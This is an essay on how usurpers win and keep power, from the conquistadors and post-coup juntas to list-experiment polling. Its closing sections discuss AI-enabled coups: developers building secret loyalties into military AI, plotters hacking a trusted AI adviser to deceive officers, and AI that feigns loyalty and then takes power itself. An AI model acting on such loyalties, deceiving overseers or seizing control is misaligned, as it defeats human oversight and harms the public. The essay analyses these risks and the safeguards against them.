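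### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three cases that a small force can take over a large society without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in just over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

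Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer beats one rival, gains allies by doing so, and uses them against the next, so he doesn't have to fight everyone at once. He also offers people a better Schelling point than the other claimants do. A Schelling point is the option people settle on without having agreed on it, because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the clock.

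The makeup of Cortés's army fits this account. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so his army was about 99 percent native.

Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, after promising to meet him in peace. For months he gave orders through his prisoner. Then he killed him, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some of the Inca generals, and ruled through puppets, chiefly Manco Inca. This shows how useful a recognized ruler can be to a conqueror with no claim of his own. Relying on one was also risky, because Manco escaped and used the same authority to raise an army. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, where native peoples with their own grievances against the Incas fought beside the Spaniards.

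Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and historians would change parts of his story. The city of Tlaxcala had never belonged to the Aztec empire, though he describes it as thinking about rebelling. It had been fighting the Aztecs for decades, and it fought Cortés too before becoming his ally in 1519. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), objects to accounts that treat allies like the Tlaxcalans as Spanish instruments. Mexico was full of hostile city-states looking for help against the strongest one. The Tlaxcalans might have seen the Spanish as a few hundred foreigners with horses and steel swords who had joined their war.

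Restall has also questioned whether Cortés governed for months through a captive Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor. Much of the evidence comes from Cortés's letters to the king of Spain. Cortés had sailed in defiance of his superiors, who sent an army to arrest him, so he badly needed the king's approval and seems to have worked harder to look legitimate in Spain than in Mexico. If Moctezuma had freely handed over his empire, as Cortés reported, the expedition had won the king a realm and the Aztecs who fought it were rebels.

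Disease also helped the Spaniards greatly. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but few Spaniards. Before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic often identified as smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro reached him. Kokotajlo answers that even a tenth of the population would have hopelessly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him. But an empire that has lost its ruler, his heir and much of its population is weaker than the number of survivors suggests, and Albuquerque only had to capture ports rather than whole empires.

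### Legitimacy or a bargain

Most of Cortés's allies seem to have made a bargain with him. Tlaxcala wanted to destroy an old enemy. Some cities stayed neutral, and others joined Cortés and later abandoned him, which suggests they were weighing who would win. The allies had little reason to think they were choosing a ruler, since the Spaniards were a small part of a large coalition. By the time the Spaniards broke their treaties and claimed the whole region, the Aztec army, which might have led a resistance, no longer existed.

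Kokotajlo's Schelling point explains the later stages of the conquest of Mexico better than the beginning. In 1519 nobody there could have expected everyone else to obey 500 strangers, but each victory gave the next city more reason to think that others would submit. Being foreign may even have helped, because cities that would never have followed one another could follow an outsider, as the Genoese clans did.

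Once in power, the Spaniards worked through local elites, since they did not at first speak the local languages, and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, as one commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out. A farmer might bring the same maize to the same lord, who now passed some of it to a Spaniard instead of an Aztec tribute collector. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) describes how Spanish institutions in central Mexico rested on the old city-states for generations. As Beetham would expect in a pre-modern state, the good opinion that mattered was the local lords', and the Spaniards won it by leaving them in office. Tlaxcala received favoured status, and its leaders later petitioned the Spanish king, citing their services. Some of them may by then have believed in his right to rule, but a petition would look much the same if they only found him useful.

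### When people stop cooperating

La Boétie advised people to stop serving their tyrant. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, measures how often such resistance succeeds. It compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns, which used strikes, boycotts and protests, succeeded 53 percent of the time, and violent ones 26 percent.

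In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) argues that movements win by pulling away the soldiers, police, business owners and civil servants on whom an autocrat relies. In 2000, Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election in Serbia. When police officers ordered to fire on the crowd in front of parliament pretended not to hear, activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realized they had won.

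The data are observational. People may choose peaceful methods where they expect the police to hesitate, and take up arms where peaceful protest has already failed. The data also leave out movements that a government crushed while they were small.

Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolence had a large advantage over violence in campaigns against a country's own government, but only a slight one in struggles against occupation or for self-determination. We would expect this difference if campaigns win by changing the minds of police and soldiers. A Serbian policeman could have had a cousin in the crowd, but a soldier in a foreign garrison is unlikely to. An occupied population can most easily win over local police and officials, so it has the most leverage over an occupier who depends on them.

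Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns have still succeeded about twice as often as armed ones over the past 125 years, but that the advantage is shrinking and both kinds now fail much more often. Governments have learned from earlier defeats. They warn recruits that a protester who puts a carnation in a gun barrel is working for foreign enemies. They pay off their inner circle in advance, purge doubtful officers, and split up the security forces so that one part can defect without the rest. They jail a few people for terrorism or treason instead of firing on crowds. After the coup in Myanmar, the new regime cut off Facebook to stop people organizing, then restored it whenever it had done something horrific to an activist and wanted the news to spread.

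Few of these measures improve people's opinion of the ruler. Most keep people from acting on their opinions, as we would expect if force were enough. Yet rulers would have little reason to go to this trouble if withdrawn cooperation were no longer dangerous, and when they teach recruits that protesters are traitors, they are trying to shape what enforcers believe. The fall in success rates is therefore strongest as evidence against the claim that a ruler needs the general public to believe in him, but it doesn't show that he can manage without his soldiers' belief.

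### What the conqueror wants

Brutality helps a conqueror as long as people can stay safe by obeying. Many Ukrainians welcomed the German army in 1941 as a relief from Stalin, but German rule was so murderous that it lost this goodwill. In Poland, Germany killed much of the educated class instead of governing through it, and the Poles built an underground state with its own courts, schools and army. Vichy France never faced resistance on that scale. Even so, the Germans left Poland only when the Red Army drove them out.

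Refusing to cooperate also costs money, so it lasts longer when somebody outside pays for it. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect reparations in coal. The German government told miners, railwaymen and officials not to work for the occupiers, and printed money to support them. With this support from outside the occupied area and skills the occupiers needed, the workers were in about as strong a position as any occupied people could hope for. They held out until September, when the government, ruined by hyperinflation, called off the resistance.

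A conqueror depends on the cooperation of the conquered when he wants them to work. The Spaniards in Mexico lived off native labour, so they had reason to keep farmers alive and local lords content. English settlers in North America mostly wanted the land, so a strike by native workers would have done them little harm. As disease and war reduced the native population, more settlers took its place. A conqueror of this kind can ignore what his victims believe and whether they cooperate. He still needs his own soldiers to obey him, unless machines can do their work.

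## How rulers manufacture legitimacy after taking power, and whether it works

Nearly everyone who takes power by force then claims it was necessary. Generals declare emergencies, promise elections and swear to uphold constitutions they have just suspended. People who think rulers need legitimacy see this as evidence, because a general who could rule by force alone would have no reason to justify himself. El-Menshawy, in *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, points to the time, money and staff that autocrats devote to legitimation, and argues that they can't keep their authority through repression and payoffs alone. But autocrats may have other reasons for justifying their rule, and their justifications may not persuade anyone.

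### What recent juntas have promised

In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. It alleged that her party had won the last election by fraud, and declared a one-year state of emergency under a constitution the army had written. The emergency lasted four and a half years, during which the junta's election commission dissolved her party. The army then held an election in three phases from December 2025, and in April 2026 the coup's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, took office as a civilian president. In July he presented parliament with a five-year plan for a modern country based on democracy and federalism, according to ABC News' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan* (2026).

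His new title hasn't ended the civil war that followed the coup. Fighting kept people in 102 of the country's 330 townships from voting, and he has promised them elections in 2027. He is still drafting young people into the army and admits that so many are leaving the country that it hurts the economy.

Guinea-Bissau's army took power on November 26, 2025, three days after a general election and before the official results came out. General Horta Inta-a, the new head of state, promised to hand power to civilians within a year. According to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), the opposition suspected the outgoing president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of arranging the coup to avoid losing the election, which he denies. A referendum then approved a constitution that greatly strengthens the presidency. When Embaló announced that he would run again, the junta said the country was not secure enough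 for a vote and purged his associates from the army, the government and the civil service.

On the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a moved the election to November 2028. He said that voting before the legal and practical conditions were in place could damage the election's credibility, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

The broken promise may still have helped him. In the first weeks after a coup, when resistance is most dangerous to a junta, a promise to leave within a year gives opponents a reason to wait. By the time they see that the general is staying, he has had a year to replace officers whose loyalty he doubts. For this to work, people must believe the promise enough to think waiting is safer than fighting, but nobody has to think he has a right to rule.

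Madagascar's Colonel Michael Randrianirina started with more goodwill. He took power in October 2025 after weeks of protests led by young people, and the High Constitutional Court swore him in three days later. But *Madagascar's Junta tightens its Authoritarian grip* (Ugbodaga, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the junta had replaced five of the court's judges, two of whom resigned while facing prosecution for "destabilising the regime". Police had also arrested, at night, several youth movement leaders who had publicly distanced themselves from the junta. The court certifies election results, so Randrianirina can now expect a favourable ruling, but it will convince fewer people.

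Captain Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso is the best candidate for a usurper who has quickly made people believe in him. He seized power in September 2022, promised elections by July 2024, and then extended his rule by five years. *Why Burkina Faso's Military Leader Ibrahim Traoré Is Back In The Spotlight*, by the journalist Sidharth Singh (August 2026), describes him as popular with many young Africans, who see him as a symbol of sovereignty and resistance to colonialism, despite growing concern about civic freedoms. His popularity is probably partly real. But admirers abroad don't have to obey or fight for him, and people in Burkina Faso who dislike him have good reason to keep quiet.

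The leaders of two other juntas have become elected presidents. Mamady Doumbouya, who took power in Guinea in 2021, won more than 86 percent of the official vote in December 2025. The Loop's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* explains that the Supreme Court certified this result by checking only whether the vote had followed existing legal procedures, not whether the competition was fair. In Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema held the election he had promised and won it with about 95 percent of the vote in April 2025, less than two years after overthrowing the Bongo family.

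### Elections and foreign money

In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) point out that a coup leader has to justify both why he should rule and how he came to power. They used data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 to study why some of these leaders hold elections and others don't. They argue that leaders who overthrew an elected president are less likely to hold an election, even though they might seem to need one most, except where US military aid depends on it.

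It makes some sense that an officer who overthrows an elected government would be less willing to hold elections. He has rejected the voters' choice, so he can't easily ask the same voters to approve of him, and the party he removed might win again. Grewal and Kureshi trace the argument through two cases. In Nigeria, Muhammadu Buhari overthrew an elected president at the end of 1983 and held no election before fellow officers removed him twenty months later. In Egypt, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi overthrew an elected president in July 2013 and had himself elected within a year, with about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid at stake.

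If this is right, the usurpers who most need to justify their seizure of power at home are the least likely to seek their people's votes, unless a foreign patron is funding them.

In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) also find that foreign money affects whether elections follow a coup. They collected data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Before 1990, the large majority of successful coups left their leaders durably in power. After 1990, 74 percent led to competitive elections within five years. Countries that depended more on Western aid were more likely to hold these elections, but only after the Cold War, when Western governments had begun to promote elections.

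Their explanation uses a simple model. Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to a coup leader, being removed is worth 0, and an election would bring in a government whose policies are worth 0.4 to him. He will refuse to hold an election as long as he thinks his chance of surviving without one is above 40 percent. A donor could lower that chance from 60 percent to 30 percent by cutting off the money for soldiers' pay. The leader would then call an election, even though no citizen's opinion of him had changed.

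Citizens may have changed their minds. The collapse of the Soviet Union freed Western governments to promote elections and also discredited one-party rule among many people living under it. But this would not easily explain why aid made a difference. A competitive election also doesn't always mean democracy. According to an essay from Oxford University Press (2016), rulers often use elections to appear democratic while rigging the system so that they can't lose.

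Foreign reactions also seem to affect how long coup leaders last. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) found that responses from governments and international organizations strongly influenced how long new leaders stayed in office after a coup, especially when the responses came from powerful actors. Foreign governments may be harsher on leaders who already look weak, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

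Pressure can also backfire. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* argues that support from foreign democracies gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections to keep that support, while condemnation pushes them towards authoritarian rule. Traoré fits the second pattern. He has fallen out with France, left the West African regional bloc and turned to Russia, so he has little to gain from an election that would please Western donors. Telling a story about foreign domination suits him better than an election and is easier than holding one.

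### Does the effort show a need?

Suppose a ruler values his office at $10 billion and a staged election costs him $50 million. The election is worth holding if it lowers his chance of losing power by at least half a percentage point. Holding it therefore shows that he expects it to help at least a little, but not that he would lose power without it. He may also be wrong about how much it helps.

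An election can help a ruler keep power even if nobody thinks it was fair or changes their opinion of him. According to *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2016), a regime that turns out supporters and security forces across the country shows the opposition that an armed fight would be futile, and shows its own officers that many people would oppose a coup. Even an obvious fraud may impress people if they think only a strong ruler could get away with it.

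A ceremony can also reassure enforcers. If a new president orders a captain to arrest a judge, the captain may worry that a later government will put him on trial for it. If a court has sworn the president in, the captain can cite that in his defence and has more reason to expect his colleagues to obey. He may also believe that the oath gave the president the right to command him. His reason for obeying may not matter until the president is in trouble.

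The political scientist Lisa Wedeen describes an alternative to persuasion in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), her study of the cult of Hafez al-Assad, who took power in Syria in a 1970 coup and ruled until he died in 2000. Official propaganda called him, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anyone believed this, including the officials who produced it, but Syrians behaved as if they revered him. Wedeen argued that the cult worked by getting people to obey in public, whatever they thought.

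An absurd slogan may show obedience better than a plausible one. A man who praises the president for building a road may mean it, but if he praises the president's gifts as a pharmacist, he shows everyone listening that he will say what he has to, and it becomes harder for them to find out who else is pretending. A ruler who mainly wanted to be believed would avoid claims that nobody could believe, so Hafez al-Assad's personality cult is evidence that he wanted something else. Gerschewski, in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, classes people who act this way as opportunists, who support a regime without considering it legitimate. Their obedience lasted long enough for Assad's son Bashar to inherit the presidency, but it didn't make the army fight for him in December 2024.

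Some efforts to build legitimacy are harder to explain if rulers don't care what people believe. China's army employs political officers throughout its ranks to teach soldiers loyalty to the Communist Party. Foreign donors don't reward this teaching, and most of it happens out of public view, so it does little to impress the opposition. The party apparently thinks soldiers' beliefs affect what they will do, although the same officers also watch for disloyalty, which would be useful even if the teaching had no effect.

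Rulers may also be trying to convince themselves. Gerschewski cites the political theorist Rodney Barker's view that self-justification is part of governing, as worship is part of religion. Slaveholders' defences of slavery are an example.

The effort rulers put into legitimizing themselves is therefore fairly good evidence that they want at least acquiescence, but weak evidence that they need anyone to believe in their right to rule. A ruler who wanted only to get aid, frighten opponents or keep officers confident would do many of the same things.

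### Asking people who may be afraid to answer

It is hard to tell whether rulers' claims to legitimacy convince people in a dictatorship, because some questions are too dangerous for pollsters to ask and fear can distort the answers to the rest, as it may have done in Venezuela. Researchers can look at behaviour instead. Gerschewski notes that those studying democracies have treated paying taxes and volunteering for the army as signs that people consider the government legitimate. Myanmar's government would do badly on army volunteering, but many people would avoid fighting in a civil war whoever was in charge.

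The list experiment is a way of asking that hides each person's answer. The best-known example concerns Vladimir Putin, who came to office through elections rather than a coup, so it is more useful for judging the method than for learning how usurpers win people over. In January 2015 researchers showed half of a sample of about 1,600 Russians the names of three politicians and asked how many of them they supported, without asking which. The other half saw the same three names plus Putin's. Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether Putin is one of the two. (Someone who sees all four names and answers "none" has, so the protection isn't perfect.)

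Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups' averages should differ only by the share of people who support Putin. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, which implies that 81 percent supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did, and the five-point gap could easily be chance. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded that his popularity was largely genuine.

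The same team ran further experiments between 2020 and 2022, after the government had become more openly repressive, and found much larger gaps. Taken at face value, these meant that many Russians were now lying to pollsters. But the team had also tried the method on people about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, such as Fidel Castro and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, report these results among others:

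| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support implied by the list |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

People seem to undercount when a list is longer, whoever is on it, and this is a likelier explanation of the gap for Putin than fear. The researchers call it artificial deflation. If the gap measured fear, Russians must have been about as afraid to admit disliking Castro and Brezhnev, yet not at all afraid to admit supporting Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just jailed. The researchers think Putin was probably about as popular as the ordinary polls suggested, and that Navalny may have been more so, but they can't be sure.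 If people undercount some politicians more than others, the lists can't measure how popular anyone is.

The change over time is more informative. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points both when interviewers asked directly and on the one list that the researchers used in both months. If people undercounted by about the same amount each time, the increase was probably genuine and the war had raised Putin's popularity within months.

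The survey asked whether people supported Putin's activities as president, not whether he had a right to the office. A leader's popularity also depends partly on how popular people think he is. The Kremlin uses Putin's ratings to justify his rule, according to Good Authority's *How popular is Putin really*, and experiments in Russian surveys have found that people support him less after learning that fewer others do. Some of his sincere support could therefore collapse in much the same way as pretended support.

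### Whether it prolongs a regime's life

Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, compared how long autocracies lasted between 1946 and 2009. They used regime type as a stand-in for the kind of claim rulers make, and did not measure whether people believed it. Kings claim to rule by birth and communist parties claim to be leading the way to utopia, while juntas usually have to present themselves as temporary. Kailitz and Stockemer then estimated the chance that each type would fall in a given year in an otherwise typical country, first without and then with controls for repression and co-optation.

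| Type of regime | Yearly chance of falling | With repression and co-optation controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 26.7% | 4.1% |
| Electoral autocracy | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Personalist | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| One-party, not communist | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Communist | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Monarchy | 3.6% | 1.6% |

If the yearly risks in the first column stayed constant, only about 4 percent of military regimes would last ten years, compared with 69 percent of monarchies. With the risks in the second column, the figures are 66 and 85 percent, and juntas appear less likely to fall than civilian one-party regimes. Most of the juntas' apparent weakness is therefore associated with how they repress and co-opt people, and may have little to do with their claim to rule.

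The second column also has problems. It covers fewer years because the data on repression begin in the 1970s. The researchers measure co-optation by whether a country has a legislature and whether it is elected. An elected parliament lets a ruler give rivals jobs, but it is also one of the main things he cites to claim legitimacy, so controlling for it may remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Their text says co-optation shortens a regime's life, but their estimates suggest the reverse, with each step up the three-point scale from no legislature to an elected one cutting the odds of a breakdown by more than half.

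These figures are weaker evidence about belief in a regime's legitimacy for two other reasons. Some juntas ended because they returned to barracks as promised, not because they failed to hold power. Kailitz and Stockemer also say that elites may defend a regime because they would be worse off without it, whether or not they think it rightful. A Saudi prince, for example, has an obvious interest in keeping the monarchy.

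Knutsen and colleagues tested the effect of elections more directly, using data on 259 autocracies in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008. They found that an election makes a regime more likely to break down in the short term, because it gives opponents a date to mobilize around and a chance to see how many of them there are. They found weaker evidence that regimes that survive this period are more stable afterwards. Both patterns were much clearer when more than one party could compete.

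Elections can endanger an authoritarian regime in the short term but help it last in the long term, as two elections in 1982 illustrate. Mexico's ruling party won 74 percent of the presidential vote and governed until 2000. In Guatemala the regime's chosen general also won, but allegations of fraud set off unrest, and officers staged a coup within weeks. The Guatemalan regime may already have been falling apart, so the election may not have caused the coup. The same problem affects other cases because rulers decide whether to hold elections partly by how secure they feel. To address it, researchers used the spread of elections among other countries to predict when a regime would hold one for reasons unrelated to its own strength. They still found the short-term danger, but the long-term benefit was much less robust.

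Holding a contested election is risky for a ruler, so he must expect to gain something substantial from it. Even if regimes become more stable afterwards, this could be because the ruler has placated rivals with seats in parliament or learned where his opponents live, rather than because voters now accept his right to rule.

### How fast, and for which audience

Foreign governments are probably the easiest audience to satisfy, since many want an excuse to resume business and the ruler needs only their acquiescence. Holding an election, or sometimes just setting a date for one, may be enough. But some governments hold out for years. Five years after the coup in Myanmar, Min Aung Hlaing was still complaining that ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries, discriminated against his country.

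Judges and officials can accept a usurper within days, as they did in Madagascar. Many believe in following the proper procedure whoever benefits, so a usurper who controls the procedure can benefit from the legitimacy the institution already had. He reduces that legitimacy each time he replaces a judge who disagrees with him.

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that leaders who illegally extend their own rule generally last longer than those who take power by coup. The authority of their office may help explain this, since people are already used to obeying it. But these leaders also have longer to put their own men in charge of the army, which could also explain the difference.

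Soldiers may obey a new ruler within hours because they expect their colleagues to. Making them believe in him should take longer, and the most reliable way to get soldiers who do may be to recruit and train new ones, which takes years.

A usurper can become popular with the general public within months if he has a hated enemy to blame or a hated predecessor to replace. It is unclear whether this popularity lasts through a lost war or a bad harvest, and Traoré, with four years in power, is too recent a case to tell. Belief in a ruler's right to rule seems to survive failure only when it rests on a claim that doesn't depend on success, such as royal birth or a revolutionary doctrine. Kailitz and Stockemer think that hardly anyone could establish a new ruling monarchy or communist regime today, so a new usurper mostly can't use the claims that go with the longest-lived regimes.

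Founding a dynasty was hard even when monarchy was normal. Henry Tudor won the English crown in battle on August 22, 1485, with a weak claim by descent. He dated his reign from the day before, which made the men who had fought for Richard III traitors. Parliament confirmed his title and he married the heiress of the rival house, but he still had to fight off pretenders for more than a decade. His son succeeded him peacefully in 1509. By then Henry had executed or imprisoned his most dangerous rivals, so it is hard to say how much of that peace came from people believing the dynasty was legitimate.

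## Whether machines can replace the people a ruler depends on

Arendt held that no government has ever rested on violence alone, but she made one exception, for robot soldiers. They "would eliminate the human factor completely," she wrote, and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button. Without them, she argued in *On Violence* (1969), even a tyrant who rules against everyone needs helpers to carry out violence, though perhaps only a few.

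Hume thought the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers. This assumes that force comes from people, which he had no reason to defend in the eighteenth century. The sultan had to lead his Mamluks by their opinions because he could not have beaten them in a fight. A ruler with enough robot soldiers could be stronger than all his subjects combined.

The regress argument would also lose its last step, that somebody at the end of the chain of enforcers must obey for a reason other than coercion, because a machine doesn't need a reason to obey. It isn't paid, has no relatives in the crowd, and doesn't change sides when a regiment defects. In the earlier example, a ruler with a million unwilling subjects needed 20,000 enforcers, 400 supervisors and eight people at the top whom he could not coerce. If 20,000 reliable robots could do the enforcers' work, he could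 dismiss the enforcers, the supervisors and the eight people at the top.

The ruler would still need people to repair the robots and update their software. If one technician can look after fifty robots, he needs 400 technicians, as many as the supervisors he dismissed. They don't have to believe he has a right to rule, since the robots can guard them too. But a technician who can alter the software might quickly turn every robot against him. A Mamluk who changed his mind about his ruler did not automatically change the minds of the other soldiers. Until machines also do the repairs and the programming, the ruler depends on fewer people, but each of them may be more dangerous to him.

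Arendt was also writing about destroying people, which is easier than governing them. In her terms, a gun produces obedience but never power. A ruler with robot soldiers could make his subjects stay indoors, leave their land or dig a ditch, but he might have more trouble getting them to design a good bridge. That would matter less to him if machines could design bridges too.

### Systems that do not refuse

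Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops Arendt's exception into a full argument. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do their jobs, and its builders could make it loyal to a single person.

A plotter with such machines would not have to persuade officers that he was winning. He might not need many machines, since plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. After the coup, strikes would do little harm if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could then replace his own supporters, including the five or six men who, in La Boétie's account, have the tyrant's ear.

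Forethought describes three ways in which a few people could gain this kind of control. The head of a government or an AI company could openly insist on systems that obey him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system, and the army could buy it without noticing. Or a small group with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking could use it to take over other people's machines or build their own.

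If a president openly demanded military systems that obey the commander-in-chief, the demand would be hard to resist because a commander-in-chief can reasonably ask for that. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires. The president would be using his office's legitimacy to get the machines, much as the German conspirators of 1944 used the army's habit of obedience. Once he had enough machines, he might no longer need that legitimacy.

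In one of Forethought's scenarios, which needs no robots, officers come to rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. This is what Singh calls "making a fact", but the message comes from a source that officers are used to trusting. The officers could still refuse, so the plotters would be exploiting their expectations rather than replacing the officers.

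The people who build military AI partly determine whether it can refuse orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from several developers, and making sure that no one can command enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would restore the check that human soldiers now provide because they can refuse orders. Leaders may resist them, and a war scare could push an army to deploy machines before testing them properly. Forethought also notes that if AI systems only appear to be loyal to a leader, his coup might succeed and last until the systems took power for themselves.

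The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, those making the argument considered such capabilities far beyond the systems of the time.

Whether machines can replace a ruler's enforcers depends on their price as well as their ability. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. In the earlier tax example, a ruler who had to compel everyone spent his whole $100 million revenue on 20,000 enforcers. Suppose 20,000 robots could do the same work, each running 2,000 hours a year. At $18 an hour they would cost $720 million, far more than the human enforcers. At $1 an hour they would cost $40 million, leaving him $60 million without anyone's willing cooperation. The argument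 that ruling by force alone is ruinously expensive therefore depends on how much enforcers cost.

### Whether states look after people they do not need

A government could also stop needing its people without anyone plotting a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on citizens for taxes, work and soldiers. A state that needed educated workers and motivated conscripts had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

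In their account, people influence the state deliberately, as when they vote, and also by being needed. They think the second kind may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it. For example, a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a mutiny, whether or not the constitution protects those families. If machines do the soldiers' work, that risk disappears and the families have only the constitution to rely on.

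In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the effect of replacing people with AI to the resource curse. Governments and companies that get their income from AI would have as little reason to look after ordinary people as rulers who live on oil revenue do. They expect companies to hire fewer junior staff first, then replace employees level by level until some companies have no human workers.

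Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 percent in an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, so it collects $300 billion. If workers earn 60 percent of that income, which is about labour's share of American output according to Kulveit and colleagues, they pay $180 billion of the tax. If they hide half their income in protest, the government loses $90 billion, or 30 percent of its revenue. If AI reduces labour's share to 10 percent, the same protest costs the government $15 billion, or 5 percent.

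However, income share can be a misleading measure of workers' power. If the remaining workers include the electricians who keep the data centres running, they could stop most of the economy by striking. Like oil workers in an oil state, they would be few but hard to ignore. Most people could lose their bargaining power while a small group gained more, until machines could do that group's jobs too.

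Rulers don't always follow this incentive. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and still looks after its citizens, probably because it was a well-established democracy before it found the oil. But Norway also needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and defend its border, so it is weak evidence of how a state would treat people it did not need at all.

Both papers are mostly about participation, not belief in the state's right to rule. A worker who despises the government produces as much taxable income as one who admires it. If the papers are right, legitimacy will matter less to rulers because they will depend less on the acquiescence it helps to secure.

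### Robots amid a hostile population

In 2026, users of LessWrong, an online forum read by many people who work on AI, argued about whether a ruler with robots could ignore the public. The essay that started the argument, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, links political systems to weapons. In one standard history, armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, and guns favoured democracies because armies then needed large numbers of ordinary men. The essay predicts that mass-produced smart weapons could break this link. A state's ability to produce weapons might no longer depend on its popularity, robots might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and finding and killing dissenters might become cheap.

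Commenters found problems with the history. One pointed out that pikes and guns had convincingly beaten cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Another thought democracy came from skilled, prosperous soldiers such as the heavy infantry of Athens, not from masses of interchangeable peasants. These objections weaken the general theory, but the prediction about robots could still be right.

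The more important objection was that robots may win battles but be useless in an occupation. On this view, the hard part of occupying a country is convincing people that the government is legitimate, and a government that can't gets almost nothing out of a modern economy. Defenders of the essay replied that a ruler with robots would not need most of the economy, only the mines and other resources that go into making more robots and goods, and that the robots could guard those.

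The sceptic answered that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile local population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or displace it. Insurgents could choose where to attack and so keep the owner from using most of the area's resources.

Suppose a mine and its factories produce 1,000 robots a year and need 3,000 to guard them. If saboteurs destroy a fifth of the guards each year, the owner loses 600 robots and has 400 new ones to spare. If they destroy two-fifths, he loses 1,200, which is 200 more than he can replace. "No number of robots" is therefore too strong, because he can keep his force if he replaces robots as fast as he loses them. But saying that robots need only guard the mines is too simple, because his losses depend on how many people want to destroy the robots and how well they can do it.

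According to one sceptical comment, which gives no source, governments lose such struggles between 5 and 20 percent of the time. Even at the higher rate, they would usually win.

Nigeria's oilfields show how this can work with human guards. In 2006 militants in the Niger Delta shut down about a quarter of the country's oil production by attacking pipelines and kidnapping workers. The government kept selling the rest. In 2009 it offered the militants an amnesty and monthly payments, and production recovered. The government didn't need local people to think it was legitimate, but it found their acquiescence worth paying for. The sceptic on LessWrong similarly expects people who can threaten each other's resources to reach settlements that look like trade.

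Robots might change this if they were better than human guards at telling an insurgent from his neighbours. Cameras and software could do some of the work of the village informers in Kalyvas's account. They would help less against a saboteur who works at the mine, because he has good reason to be there.

The mine's owner would also need chips, motors and batteries for his robots, and their materials and parts come from many countries. He would have to guard or replace that whole supply chain to be independent of human goodwill, while insurgents would need to destroy only one part of it that he could not repair.

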